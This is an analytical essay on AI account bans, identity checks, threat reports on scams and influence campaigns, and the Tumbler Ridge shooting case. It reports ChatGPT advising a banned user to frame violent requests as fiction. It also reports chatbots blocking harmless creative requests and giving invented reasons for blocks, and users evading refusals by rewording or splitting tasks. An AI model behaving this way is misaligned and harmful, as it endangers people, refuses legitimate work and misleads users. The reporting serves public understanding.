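If half of the wrongly banned users appealed and 80% of them succeeded, 42,000 overturns would mean 105,000 wrongful bans, or 0.9% of the total. If only one in ten appealed and half of those succeeded, there would be 840,000 wrongful bans, or 7.4%. The published figures fit both cases equally well. Anthropic may also restore some accounts as a second chance, which would make the number of wrongful bans smaller.

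The rise in successful appeals from 3.3% to 10.6% is just as hard to interpret. Anthropic may have made more mistakes, or it may have become better at correcting them. One faulty detection rule could have banned tens of thousands of accounts that the company later restored all at once.

A random audit would answer the question much better. Anthropic could draw 2,000 bans at random, including ones that nobody appealed, and give them to experienced reviewers who do not know what the first decision was based on. If 3% turned out to be wrong, the margin of error would be about three-quarters of a percentage point either way. At 15 minutes a case, the audit would take 500 hours, which is little work for a company of this size. Separate samples for each ban reason would be even more useful, because bans for fraud and bans for living in an unsupported country are prone to different errors. The auditors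 would sometimes have to contact the user, since the files may not show whether an account with an odd payment card belonged to a real person.

According to the European Commission, about 30% of appeals on online platforms succeed, nearly three times Anthropic's latest rate. The appeals differ too much for this gap to show that Anthropic makes better original decisions or judges appeals more harshly. Appeals on social networks mostly concern a single post, so the user knows what is in dispute and a reviewer can look at the post and decide. Anthropic's appeals concern whole accounts, where the evidence may be a pattern over several weeks, and many of the people appealing may run fake accounts for a living. EU law also gives users of online platforms rights to an explanation and a complaint procedure, which probably helps them argue their case.

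### New accounts and identity checks

A ban closes an account but does not stop its owner from opening another. The customer with the rejected credit card signed up again with the same details and a different card. Innocent people and fraudsters can both return this way, with just a new email address and perhaps a new phone number. The provider then has to start collecting evidence again. It can try to link the new account to the old one through the device, card or network, but people in the same family or office share those too.

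Identity checks make bans harder to evade, because most people can't easily present a second identity. Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) reports that Anthropic asks some users to prove who they are, for example before they can use particular features or as part of a routine security check. An outside firm, Persona, collects and holds a photograph of a passport, driving licence or national identity card, and sometimes a live selfie. Anthropic remains legally responsible for the data and can look at the records through Persona when it considers an appeal. It says it does not train its models on this data.

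Even with those limits, users lose considerable privacy. People tell an assistant about their illnesses, debts and marriages, and a verified account links all of it to a legal name and a face. A thief who broke into Persona would get documents that their owners cannot change as easily as a password. Some people have no valid identity document, and others will stop using the service rather than hand one over. A well-funded fraud operation can buy stolen documents or pay people to sit for the selfie. Checking everyone would therefore burden harmless users heavily and stop mostly the less determined offenders. Anthropic describes its checks as limited to suspicious accounts or dangerous features, which is easier to justify.

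An identity check can also cause another wrongful ban. In October 2026, Russian citizens reported losing their Claude accounts immediately after uploading their passports, according to Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026). One was living on a four-year visa in New Zealand, where Anthropic offers Claude. He had paid for his subscription two days before the ban and got no explanation. Other reports came from users in Georgia and Armenia. One person could still export his chats but failed to recover his account on appeal.

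Anthropic's published rules concern where people are and do not mention nationality. A passport is poor evidence of where its holder lives, so if the company treated Russian passports as a sign of living in Russia, it banned people who had broken no rule. Nobody outside Anthropic knows whether it did. The complaints come from people who chose to post them, and whatever led to the check, such as using a VPN to hide their location, may also have led to the ban. Meduza found that some holders of Chinese passports had passed the check. Anthropic had not commented on the complaints.

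The user in Georgia published a letter that he said came from Anthropic's security team. It said that automated systems had detected "a large number of signals" of policy violations and that staff had confirmed the finding, but it didn't say what he had done. Tech Times UK notes that nobody has independently verified that the letter is real. If it is, the human check was probably brief. Reviewing 63,000 bans a day would take about 315 people, each handling 200 cases a day with no days off. Anthropic could employ that many, but it seems more likely that staff approve many bans in batches of similar accounts.

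### Whole companies locked out

The clearest case of a wrongful ban involved Belo, a financial technology company in Argentina. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* (2026) reported that Anthropic shut more than 60 of Belo's accounts on 17 April 2026. Employees lost their conversation histories and the connections they had built between Claude and other software. The company received an email about an unspecified violation and a link to a Google Form for appeals. According to NDTV, Belo executive Patricio Molina wrote that the company did not have the "faintest idea" which rule it had broken.

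Molina complained publicly on X, and Anthropic restored the accounts after 15 hours. Belo appears to have received no explanation except that the ban was a false positive. The OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Wrongly Suspends Fintech Firm's Accounts, Disrupting Operations* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, also attributes the ban to a mistake by automated safeguards. Tom's Hardware could not tell whether Anthropic would have acted as fast without the bad publicity. Other users claimed they had been filling in the same form for months.

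An employee of an agricultural technology company, writing as alpinisme, described a similar ban that month in *Anthropic bans orgs without warning*. About 70 people found their accounts suspended on a Monday morning. Each email contained a link for a personal appeal, so the employee assumed that the ban was individual until colleagues compared notes and realised that everyone was affected. Anthropic had not warned the firm's administrators. Raw Signal quotes what seems to be another post about the same company. According to that post, the company had about 110 users, and its administrators could no longer see their bills because their email addresses had been banned too. It is not known whether this ban was a mistake.

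According to BestHub, an industry blog, one company founder believes that Anthropic suspends a whole organisation after a violation signal from any one of its accounts. If he is right, the risk of a wrongful ban grows with the number of accounts a firm has. If each account had a 0.1% chance of raising a false signal in a year, the risk would be 0.1% for someone with a single personal account and about 7% for a company with 70 accounts.

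Banning a whole organisation can make sense if it exists to commit fraud, because an employee whose account is closed can use a colleague's. But most companies with 70 subscriptions are legitimate businesses. Unless the danger is immediate, Anthropic could suspend only the account in question, tell the administrator and give the firm a day to respond. It would lose little by waiting, since it already knows who pays for the subscriptions.

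Individuals are less likely to get attention than Belo was. 新智元 describes a developer whose expensive Max subscription stopped working on 3 October. Anthropic rejected his first appeal with a general reference to the usage policy and his second by saying the decision was final. BestHub also reports that Anthropic admitted "unintended collateral damage" in January after it tightened security against outside tools, and that it wrongly flagged several paying customers as under age. These reports are second-hand or come from the users themselves, and some people who claim innocence online are presumably guilty.

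### The Chicago study

Complaints about vague reasons and unanswered appeals began before Anthropic's ban wave and also involve services other than Claude. Gao, Chen and colleagues at the University of Chicago examined these complaints in *I Cannot Write This Because It Violates Our Content Policy* (2025). They first read the published rules of 14 American services that generate text or images, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Midjourney. They then studied what users of six of these services wrote on Reddit about moderation of creative work, such as stories and pictures.

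The rules of all 14 services banned attempts to get around their restrictions, and 12 services made users responsible for what they generated. Only five clearly described a way to appeal outside the courts, and most of those appeals covered only account restrictions. A user whose harmless request was blocked usually had no way to report the mistake. The rules were spread across 44 web pages.

For the second step, the researchers searched seven Reddit forums for 16 words such as "ban", "filter" and "appeal", and found 5,185 posts. They removed the irrelevant ones by hand, leaving 1,123, and analysed a random sample of 130 together with 3,839 comments. At least two researchers coded each post.

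| What users described | Services, out of six |
|---|---|
| The service blocked plainly malicious requests | 6 |
| It ignored the context of creative work | 6 |
| It blocked harmless requests | 5 |
| It treated similar requests differently | 5 |
| It gave unclear explanations | 5 |
| Its published criteria were unclear | 3 |
| Its appeals worked badly | 3 |

One user asking for a portrait found that the word "headshot" was forbidden, presumably because of its violent meaning. Another could not get a picture of Batman and Catwoman marrying but could get one of Nightwing and Starfire, two other comic-book heroes. Users who asked the chatbot why it had blocked something often got an invented reason, because the model had no information about what had triggered the filter. One user whom OpenAI had banned over image requests waited five months to get the account back. Another received so many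 needless warnings that they became afraid to try new ideas and gave up on the tool.

The numbers in the table show how widespread each complaint was among the services, not how often it occurred. People post on Reddit when something has annoyed them, the researchers could not check the stories, and they found only seven posts about one of the six services, Perplexity. They collected the data in 2024, so the specific errors are out of date, but the complaints about explanations and appeals closely resemble what banned Claude users wrote two years later.

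Gao and colleagues recommend that services tell users which rule they broke and at what stage the system intervened, and that they publish any lists of banned words. They also suggest milder responses, such as a warning or a modified reply, when a mistake is likely. Full explanations are risky because a professional fraudster who learns exactly how he was detected will avoid it next time. But a provider could name the rule and the approximate date of the offence without revealing how it found out. With that information, the administrators at Belo would have known where to look.

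### The rule against cruelty to Claude

In October 2026, Anthropic added a rule to protect its models rather than other people. Its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), which took effect on 12 November, mostly clarifies existing rules on subjects such as fake accounts and weapons, but it also forbids "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards the company's models, as CBS News reported in *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model*. Anthropic says the rule applies only in extreme cases, where someone is repeatedly cruel for no discernible purpose. Ordinary frustration, arguing with Claude, dark fiction and research on models are exempt.

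The main sanction is mild. EconoTimes' *Anthropic to Prohibit Sustained, Needless Abuse of AI Models Nov. 12* reports that Claude can end the conversation, but the user can then start another one. Anthropic first gave two models this ability in August 2025, to use after attempts to change the subject had failed. Claude is not supposed to end a conversation if the user seems likely to hurt themselves or someone else.

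It is less clear whether users can also lose their accounts for cruelty. Replying to a post about the rule, an Anthropic employee said that ending conversations would remain the main response, and *Anthropic is cracking down on people who bully Claude* (Sood, 2026) noted that the wording does not mention bans. *Anthropic Bans Cruelty Toward Claude* (CubicleZombie, 2026) said that account restrictions were possible. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) supports that reading, since it allows the company to suspend or close an account whenever it suspects a violation of any rule.

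The argument for the rule is precautionary. Before the August 2025 launch, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4 consistently avoided harmful tasks, showed what looked like distress when users pushed it, and tended to end abusive conversations when it could. Goa (2026), in *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude, Still Won’t Say What It Protects*, stresses that the company treats this as a pattern of behaviour and leaves open whether Claude feels anything. In April 2025, Kyle Fish, who researches model welfare at Anthropic, put the chance that a current model was conscious at about 15%. If that is anywhere near right, preventing pointless cruelty is worth the small inconvenience of a closed chat. Jackson Stakeman, a manager at the AI services firm Sparq, argues that the rule is justified whether or not Claude is conscious, because AI systems reflect what people put into them, at scale.

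Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, believes that consciousness is very probably biological and that AI systems do not feel or suffer. He also calls Anthropic's reasoning circular, because the company trains Claude on a document that describes its moral status as uncertain and then takes the resulting behaviour seriously. When asked, Claude Opus 4.6 put its own chance of being conscious at 15 to 20%, and Suleyman's objection is strong against this evidence because a model could easily have picked up such an answer in training. The objection is weaker against the argument from precaution, which needs only real doubt about Claude's moral status and does not depend on what Claude says about itself. Suleyman also fears that people may be unable to control a highly capable system that believes it has rights. Others, including The A.V. Club in *Anthropic updates policies to outlaw "abusing"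 its imaginary friends*, found the rule funny.

The rule is also hard to apply, because someone has to decide that a user had no purpose, and a person testing how Claude reacts to insults may not say so. If Claude ends that conversation by mistake, the tester loses perhaps a minute opening a new one, whereas a mistaken ban would send him to the Google Form. Goa adds that Anthropic has never published how often Claude ends conversations, so nobody outside the company can check its claim that the vast majority of users will never see it happen.

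## Scams and influence campaigns: OpenAI's threat reports

Professional scammers and propagandists mostly ask AI agents for help with ordinary tasks, such as translating a message, writing a dating profile or tidying a spreadsheet. Millions of honest users ask for the same things, so filters that check one request at a time, like those on Fable 5, usually don't flag these requests.

OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) gives the example of a scam in which people who answered a text message about investing ended up in a WhatsApp group. Half a dozen supposed investors were chatting there, some keen and some doubtful. The scammers had invented the whole conversation and had ChatGPT translate it from Chinese in a single block. On its own, the request was just to translate a group chat. OpenAI could see the rest of the scam because the scammers had texted one of its investigators.

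OpenAI and Anthropic publish some of their investigations as threat reports. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) places much of the abuse in a "gray zone" of requests that may be innocent or harmful depending on the context. OpenAI therefore looks for patterns of behaviour across many requests. From February 2024 to October 2025, it reported on more than 40 networks.

### Date Bait and False Witness

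OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes seven operations. One, which it calls Date Bait, was a romance scam aimed at young Indonesian men and very probably run from Cambodia. The scammers used ChatGPT to write advertisements for a fake dating and escort service, then paid to show them on social media to men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining. The ads led to a chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist, which sent the men to the messaging app Telegram.

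There, staff used ChatGPT and automated replies to keep up the romance until a "mentor" took over and pressed each man to pay for a series of "missions", such as buying a VIP card. Finally, the scammers invented one large fee, which they called the "kill", and blocked the man once he had paid all he could. One letter demanded 20.5 million rupiah. OpenAI converts this to $12,000, but at the exchange rate of the time it was about $1,200.

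The scam network also used ChatGPT to translate between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking workers, and to produce daily reports estimating how much each victim could still pay. Such a report looks suspicious on its own, so better checks on single requests might have caught some of this activity. A few users gave their occupation as "scammer" when they asked for tax advice.

OpenAI mentions no refusals in the case and does not explain how it found the network. The scammers' messages suggest they were dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and taking thousands of dollars a day. OpenAI could not verify this, and the scammers may have exaggerated when reporting to their boss.

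The scam that OpenAI calls False Witness targeted people who had already lost money to fraud. The scammers, very probably in Cambodia, posed as at least six law firms, as real lawyers and as the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, and offered to get the money back. They promised to charge nothing until they had recovered everything, then asked for a 15% "service fee" or a deposit in advance. They mostly used ChatGPT to translate messages to and from victims, sometimes asking it to write like a lawyer.

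They also had it make forged lawyers' registration records, a New York State Bar Association membership card and confidentiality agreements meant to stop victims from seeking advice. OpenAI again reports no refusals. The lack of refusals is harder to excuse here than for translated letters, which are usually innocent, because few people have an honest use for a fake bar card. A check on the finished image could have blocked the card without any knowledge of the network.

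The rest of the scam took place on social media, messaging apps and fake websites, including an imitation of the FBI centre's site with a complaint button that opened a Telegram chat. OpenAI does not say what first led it to the accounts. It found no sign that the firms had licensed lawyers, and some of their street addresses did not seem to exist. Individual victims may have lost thousands of dollars. That figure also comes from the scammers, but the FBI and at least one impersonated firm had publicly warned about the scam, so the evidence of real harm is stronger than for Date Bait.

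### Cyber Special Operations

An influence operation tries to sway public opinion or silence critics while hiding who is behind it. In mid-October 2025, a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked for help planning one against Sanae Takaichi, who soon became Japan's prime minister. She had criticised China's treatment of people in Inner Mongolia. The user proposed sending politicians complaints from invented foreign residents and using fake accounts to stir up anger about living costs and American tariffs.

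ChatGPT refused, but about two weeks later the same user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign. The operators had gone ahead without ChatGPT, and the posts OpenAI later found did not appear to come from its models.

The user had ChatGPT edit many such reports on what they called "cyber special operations". One mentioned 300 operators in a single province. Others described similar teams elsewhere, thousands of fake accounts, and operators running Chinese models such as DeepSeek and Qwen on their own computers. When a model runs locally, no provider can read the requests or close the account.

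Some of the tactics used content moderation against dissidents. According to the user, operators insulted the dissident Hui Bo on X until he argued back, then filed thousands of complaints about his replies. X restricted his account, but OpenAI could not confirm that the complaints were the reason. Operators also reportedly posed as US immigration officials to warn a dissident that his or her public statements were illegal.

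OpenAI does not say how it noticed the account, but it checked the user's claims by searching the web. A rare hashtag from the progress report appeared on several sites from late October. Another report described a website that OpenAI had connected to an earlier Chinese campaign in 2024.

Hardly anyone saw the attacks on Takaichi. The YouTube videos had fewer than ten views each, and the most popular image on the art site Pixiv had 108. Platforms removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts in the first few days, by the user's count. In the wider effort, one unit recorded over 50,000 posts on Western platforms, and fewer than 150 of them (0.3%) received more than 300 shares or comments. View counts are a poor measure of intimidation, however, because a threat only has to reach the person it targets.

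If OpenAI had closed the account as soon as ChatGPT refused the plan, it would not have seen the progress report two weeks later. Investigators can learn a lot from an account that stays open, but its owner can also keep using it.

### How investigators connect accounts

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, a page about its investigations team, lists detection tools, enforcement staff, outside partners and public information as the team's sources of leads. Once investigators have one suspicious account, they look for others that share a technical detail with it, such as an email address or a server, or a habit, such as working hours or a prompt repeated word for word. They also search social media for text that matches the model's replies.

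Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a September report on eight months of cases, gives examples of several of these methods. A French advertising agency used Claude to fill about 70 fake news websites with at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. The sites looked independent, but they shared hosting, and on one day they published almost identical articles about Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other. In another case, Iranian propagandists used VPNs and foreign phone numbers to hide their identity, but they told Claude where they worked.

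A single signal of this kind is weak evidence. If a signal occurs in 1 of every 1,000 accounts, it would match 1.2 million of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users. Three such signals together would match only about one account by chance if they were independent. In practice, signals often occur together for innocent reasons, as when colleagues at a translation agency use the same standard prompt during the same working hours.

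OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes an X account in a newly found Chinese network that had posted images of the Philippine president also used by an older network. OpenAI reasonably did not treat the shared images as enough to connect the two networks, since anyone can copy an image. It was more confident about a group of X accounts that were created in late 2025, had few followers, promoted one another's posts and quoted the same stranger within a few hours of each other.

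### Why tips matter

An AI provider may see a campaign while its operators are still drafting it, but can't see what happens once the text leaves the service. A social network sees the posts and how people respond but not the prompts, and a bank may see only the payments. When an operation uses models from several companies, each provider sees only part of the preparation. For example, a network in Bangladesh used Claude to write 1,500 descriptions of images for fake news stories. Claude could not generate the images, so the operator probably took the descriptions to another company's model.

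Tips help fill these gaps. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (July 2026) describes a network in Cambodia that the company began investigating after a tip from WhatsApp. The network ran romance, investment and gambling scams and posed as police officers collecting fines, so a search for only one type of fraud would have missed much of its activity.

Some of the conversations mentioned workers' debts, apparent detention and attempts to escape, so the people typing may have been victims of trafficking. Closing their accounts does not help them, but OpenAI also passed information to the authorities, who might be able to help.

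Anthropic's investigations of two of the nine influence operations in its September report began with outside tips. The table compares these and some other operations by their score on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 (content that stays in one community on one platform) to 6.

| Operation | Reported by | First lead | Breakout score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pro-Russian articles on African news sites | OpenAI | Meta | 4 |
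| Pro-Russian radio in the Central African Republic | Anthropic | Researchers tracking the Wagner Group | 4 |
| Fake news for rural Bangladesh | Anthropic | Own investigation | 3 |
| French agency's 70 news sites | Anthropic | Own investigation | 2 |
| Election platform in Malaysia | Anthropic | Own detection | 2 |
| Political tweets in Kenya | Anthropic | OpenAI | 1 |

The two operations that scored 4 got their material into established media, while the French agency wrote thousands of articles and found almost no readers. A Russian network gave OpenAI something close to an experiment on how the posting account affects a tweet's reach. The network generated seven tweets from one prompt, and different X accounts posted six of them. One posted by an account with over 600,000 followers got more than 150,000 views, and one posted by an account with 827 followers got 57. Social networks can probably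 do more to limit a campaign's audience than the company whose model wrote the text.

Providers that share tips can also spread mistakes. If one provider wrongly labels a marketing firm as a propaganda network and the others act on that label without checking it, the firm loses access to all of their services. Anthropic says it did its own investigation after OpenAI's tip about Kenya, which is a sensible safeguard.

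### Old methods, lower costs

In October 2025, OpenAI argued that the attackers it banned were adding AI to their existing methods. It found no evidence that its models had given hackers new offensive abilities. Scammers likewise used ChatGPT mainly to work faster and on a larger scale.

This fits most of the published cases. Romance scams and fake lawyers are much older than ChatGPT. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) took a similar view of hacking in its November 2026 post *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reported that none of the weaknesses the agency saw attackers exploit were new. The NCSC's evidence is useful because it comes from the organisations under attack and doesn't depend on what an AI company's classifiers catch.

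The companies' own reports are weaker evidence for the claim. Investigators look for patterns they know, so they are more likely to find familiar scams than unfamiliar ones, which should make abuse look less inventive than it is. The companies then choose which cases to publish, and Anthropic says its cases are the most notable and novel it has found, not typical ones. That choice should make abuse look more inventive than it is, and nobody outside the companies can tell which effect is larger.

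Commercial interests may also affect what OpenAI chooses to report. OpenAI devoted half of its June 2026 report to Chinese accounts that blamed data centres for rising American electricity prices, and much of the rest to a network that spread false claims about stolen ChatGPT data. Neither campaign attracted much of an audience, and OpenAI gave the activity the lowest Breakout score. The evidence of a covert operation looks good, but OpenAI needs data centres and benefits when readers associate opposition to them with Beijing.

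OpenAI estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times more often than scammers use it to commit them. This ratio does not compare benefit with harm, because a scammer can write a message once and send it to 10,000 phones, while each recipient has to ask about it separately. The estimate also leaves out any scam that OpenAI fails to recognise.

Even if scammers use AI only for old methods, making those methods cheaper can create many more victims. Suppose a scammer spends $20 in wages on each target, and 1 in 100 pays him $1,500. He takes in an average of $15 per target, so he loses $5. If AI cuts his costs to $5, he makes $10 per target and can profit by contacting as many people as possible. Anthropic argues in its September report that AI similarly made some hacking targets worth attacking that had not been before.

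By 2026, attackers were also delegating more of their work to AI. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for hacking-related violations between March 2025 and March 2026. It concluded that the most dangerous users now stood out for how well they coordinated AI agents rather than for their technical skill. Several of the influence operations in its September report kept their instructions in permanent files and needed little supervision. One, linked to an exiled Iranian opposition group, had Claude study about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist and then chat in his name with his contacts, who apparently did not know AI was involved.

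Impersonation is old, but holding a convincing conversation in someone else's style used to require a skilled person for each victim. Similarly, Claude enabled a Chinese operator who knew no Arabic to try to recruit informants in Syria in the local dialect. OpenAI's claim is therefore more accurate about the methods than about who can use them.

### Whether bans stop abuse or move it

Martin's article also suggests that attackers can turn to open models or illegal resellers after a ban. The NCSC had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. It attributed the lower costs largely to widely available hacking software combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". Anyone can download and run an open model. A reseller sells access to a commercial model through accounts that the provider did not mean to share.

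Resellers make it harder to monitor accounts. If 200 customers send requests through one account, a scammer's messages are mixed with other people's homework questions, and a customer who moves to another reseller leaves their earlier requests behind under the old account. Some resellers also defraud their customers. Anthropic found one group that sold discounted "Claude" access, secretly supplied a different model and stole its customers' Anthropic login details. In another case, hackers used a stolen access key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A provider that sees only the account could easily blame the key's owner.

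The NCSC was describing hacking, and its findings do not show that the attackers had ever lost a ChatGPT or Claude account. The threat reports contain more direct evidence of banned users returning or moving to another service. OpenAI banned an influence network in 2024 and later linked the same actor to an operation that Anthropic exposed in 2025. The Kenyan operator whom Anthropic banned had already been returning to ChatGPT, and the Bangladeshi operator rotated through 29 Claude accounts. Scam centres often try to restart after a ban. When WhatsApp closed one network's investment groups, the scammers told their targets that a competitor had made false complaints.

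Users can also get around refusals. The operators of the Malaysian election platform reworded requests that Claude had turned down and kept building it. An Iranian hacker had nine of ten openly malicious requests refused, but did better after splitting the work into small, harmless-looking pieces. A ban can come too late to stop a project. A consultant in Mali used Claude to design a surveillance system covering about 25 million SIM cards, and the system kept running on a local model after Anthropic closed his account.

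Still, a network that loses its accounts has to find new ones, rebuild its prompts and perhaps accept a worse model. The Chinese operators in OpenAI's June report could have used free Chinese models, but they used VPNs to reach ChatGPT. OpenAI does not know why. Most likely, ChatGPT was better or more convenient for their work, so losing it would have made that work harder. Anthropic also closed several influence operations before they had built an audience. Losing its accounts may be enough to end a small-time scam business, but a police force with 300 operators in one province will probably carry on.

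Bans probably delay weak groups more than strong ones, but the published evidence doesn't show by how much. Neither company reports how long banned networks take to return or how much less they post afterwards. A provider could estimate both by continuing to search for a network's distinctive prompts and asking social media platforms to count its posts for three months before and after a ban. If posting stopped for good, the ban probably worked, but if it recovered within a week with text from another model, the network had switched models. A fall in detected abuse isn't enough to tell whether people have stopped, because an operator who moves to a local model also disappears from the provider's records.

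## Warnings of violence: ChatGPT and the Tumbler Ridge shooting

Closing an account may stop a small scam, but a person who wants to kill people can do so without ChatGPT, so a provider that finds such a user also has to decide whether to tell the police. OpenAI faced that decision in June 2025, after its software flagged Jesse Van Rootselaar's conversations about gun violence. Van Rootselaar was a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. OpenAI closed her account and did not contact the police.

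Van Rootselaar kept using ChatGPT through a second account. On 10 February 2026, aged 18, she killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home, then five children and an educational assistant at the local secondary school. She wounded 27 other people before killing herself. OpenAI found the second account only after her name became public, and passed information about it to the police, according to EconoTimes' *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Engaged With Teen’s Attack Planning Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026).

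Later that month, the Wall Street Journal revealed that some OpenAI employees had wanted to report the first account (Harrison Dupré, *Mass Murderer’s Chilling ChatGPT Logs Revealed*, 2026). In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police. Also in April, victims' families filed seven lawsuits in federal court in California. On 2 September, students, teachers and the school's principal also sued, alleging a "conscious decision" not to warn anyone (The Straits Times, *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting*, 2026). The province's premier, David Eby, blamed OpenAI for these 30 new suits, saying it had walked away from mediation (Winnipeg Free Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026).

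On 21 September, British Columbia and the local school board sued as well. They want OpenAI to pay for policing, health care and a new school to replace the one the province is demolishing. They also want the court to order the company to change how it detects and responds to conversations about violence, according to TechSpot's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026).

### What is agreed and what is disputed

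Both sides accept that OpenAI flagged the account, banned it and made no report. They disagree about who decided not to report it. The plaintiffs say OpenAI's Intelligence and Investigations Team, which includes specialists in threat assessment and counterterrorism, recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP). In an amended complaint of 8 December, they allege that the company rejected this advice twice. They say its leaders feared that handing over the chats would expose the company to lawsuits and hurt its valuation. The province's suit, citing whistleblowers who spoke to the Wall Street Journal, names Altman among those who refused.

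OpenAI denies that Altman was involved or that the company was protecting its valuation or public image. Both denials could be true even if investigators recommended a report and a manager below Altman turned them down. Based on the newspaper's account, there was probably some disagreement among staff. So far, the plaintiffs have only inferred the alleged motive, and they would probably need internal messages to prove it.

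How specific the conversations were is also disputed. The court released the logs on 8 December, which let reporters read many of the conversations, but the reviewers in June 2025 could have seen only what Van Rootselaar had written by then. In December 2024, she told ChatGPT that she wanted to "go on like, a historical shooting", Harrison Dupré reports. In May 2025, ChatGPT wrote scenes for her in which victims in a shopping mall begged for their lives.

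Much of the worst material came from Van Rootselaar's second account. ABC News' *ChatGPT helped school shooter avoid detection as she plotted mass killing* (2026) describes what the complaint quotes from it. She told ChatGPT that she had lost her previous account over violent content, and it advised her to present such requests as fiction. In the following months, ChatGPT helped her fix a 3D-printed ammunition magazine. On the day of the attack, it answered her questions about when school shootings usually happen.

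These exchanges are strong evidence about how ChatGPT behaved, but they could not have informed the decision in June 2025. By then, the reviewers had months of violent fantasy and at least one statement that sounds like intent, if they read back that far. The user had also said she was a teenager in Tumbler Ridge. In a letter to Canadian officials on 26 February 2026, OpenAI said the reviewers had not found "credible and imminent planning", its threshold for a police report at the time. Its lawyers add that there was no mention of the school or any of the plaintiffs in more than 10,000 messages.

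OpenAI was probably right that the attack was not imminent in June 2025, since it was eight months away. But this shows a flaw in the threshold more than it justifies the decision. A test of imminence suits a user who writes that he is leaving the house with a gun, but not someone whose plans develop over a year, particularly if the provider closes the account and can no longer see whether they become more concrete. Leaving the account open would also have done harm, because ChatGPT was reinforcing the fantasies.

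OpenAI also defends ChatGPT's replies by citing more than 1,800 refusals and more than 500 suggestions that Van Rootselaar seek professional help, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). The refusals gave limited protection because she often got an answer by sending the same prompt again. The company could also have treated them as a warning sign. If many of the 1,800 came from the second account, OpenAI had months to notice that account.

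Nobody knows whether a report would have prevented the attack. The province alleges in its complaint that "one telephone call to the RCMP" could have prevented it. The police had already visited the family's home several times over mental health concerns and had once temporarily taken away the family's guns. An officer who received OpenAI's report could have connected it with that history and might have removed the guns again. But the police already knew a good deal about her and had not prevented the attack.

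US prosecutors have charged a woman in Washington state with conspiracy, saying that she chatted with Van Rootselaar for months, gave her advice and agreed to livestream the attack. A report from OpenAI would have had a real chance of interrupting the plan, but it is hard to say whether that chance was above 50%, which is roughly what the plaintiffs will have to show.

### From a flag to a police report

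OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) explains how the company handles users who may be violent. OpenAI published it on 28 April 2026, a day before the educational assistant's family sued. The process may have been different in June 2025, but the stages described in the statement help show where the Tumbler Ridge case went wrong.

| Stage | What OpenAI says it does | Van Rootselaar's case |
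|---|---|---|
| Detection | Software scans what users write and how they behave | Flagged the first account |
| Human review | Trained staff read the flagged chat in context | Found grounds for a ban |
| Ban | OpenAI closes the account and looks for the user's others | Missed the second account |
| Deeper investigation | Staff rate the danger against set criteria | Investigators allegedly urged a report |
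| Referral | OpenAI notifies the police | Did not happen |

Detection relies on classifiers, larger models that reason about a conversation, lists of blocked terms and hash matching. OpenAI notes that a message that looks harmless on its own can look worrying in the context of a long conversation or several conversations.

The reviewers then look at the flagged exchange, the conversations around it and any pattern over time. They can dismiss the flag, decide that the user broke the rules, or pass the case on because the user may commit violence. Whether a user broke the rules is a separate judgement from whether they are dangerous, since someone who jokes about bombing an airport may deserve a ban without being dangerous, and reviewers may be alarmed by a user who has never asked for anything the rules forbid.

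OpenAI says it has zero tolerance for people who use its tools to assist in violence. When it bans someone, it aims to close their other accounts and stop them from opening new ones. In this case that failed, and reports differ on how. CTV's *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* (Weichel, 2026) reports that Van Rootselaar opened a second account to get round the ban, whereas *Your ChatGPT Conversations Are Not Private* (Lee, 2026) reports that a second account "stayed active". If the second account already existed in June, OpenAI only had to link two existing accounts, but if she opened it later, the company had to recognise a returning user, which is harder.

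Only a small number of cases get a deeper investigation. Staff assess the overall risk using structured criteria, with advice from mental health and behavioural experts on difficult cases. OpenAI notifies the police when it finds an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others". It can find such a risk even if the user has not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack.

An earlier OpenAI policy, described by Gizmodo, also sent conversations about harming others to human reviewers, who could report an imminent threat to the police. The main change is in how much evidence the company wants before it reports someone, and outsiders can't judge that from the published wording. The new wording still includes "imminent", which could be read broadly enough to cover a case like Van Rootselaar's or narrowly enough to leave it out again.

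### Changes after the shooting

Canadian officials summoned OpenAI after news of the ban came out. In its February letter, the company said that it had loosened its referral criteria, would set up direct contact with Canadian authorities and was getting better at detecting people who return after a ban. Detecting them matters even when police are not involved, since Van Rootselaar was able to keep talking to ChatGPT for eight more months on a second account.

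In July, OpenAI began notifying parents when it bans their teenager over violence. Engadget's *OpenAI will start notifying parents if their teen has been kicked off* describes an example the company published, in which the parent gets an alert about an important update, with a link to a message that OpenAI has deactivated the account for breaking its rules on acts of violence. Moonshot, a firm that works against online violence, helped design the feature.

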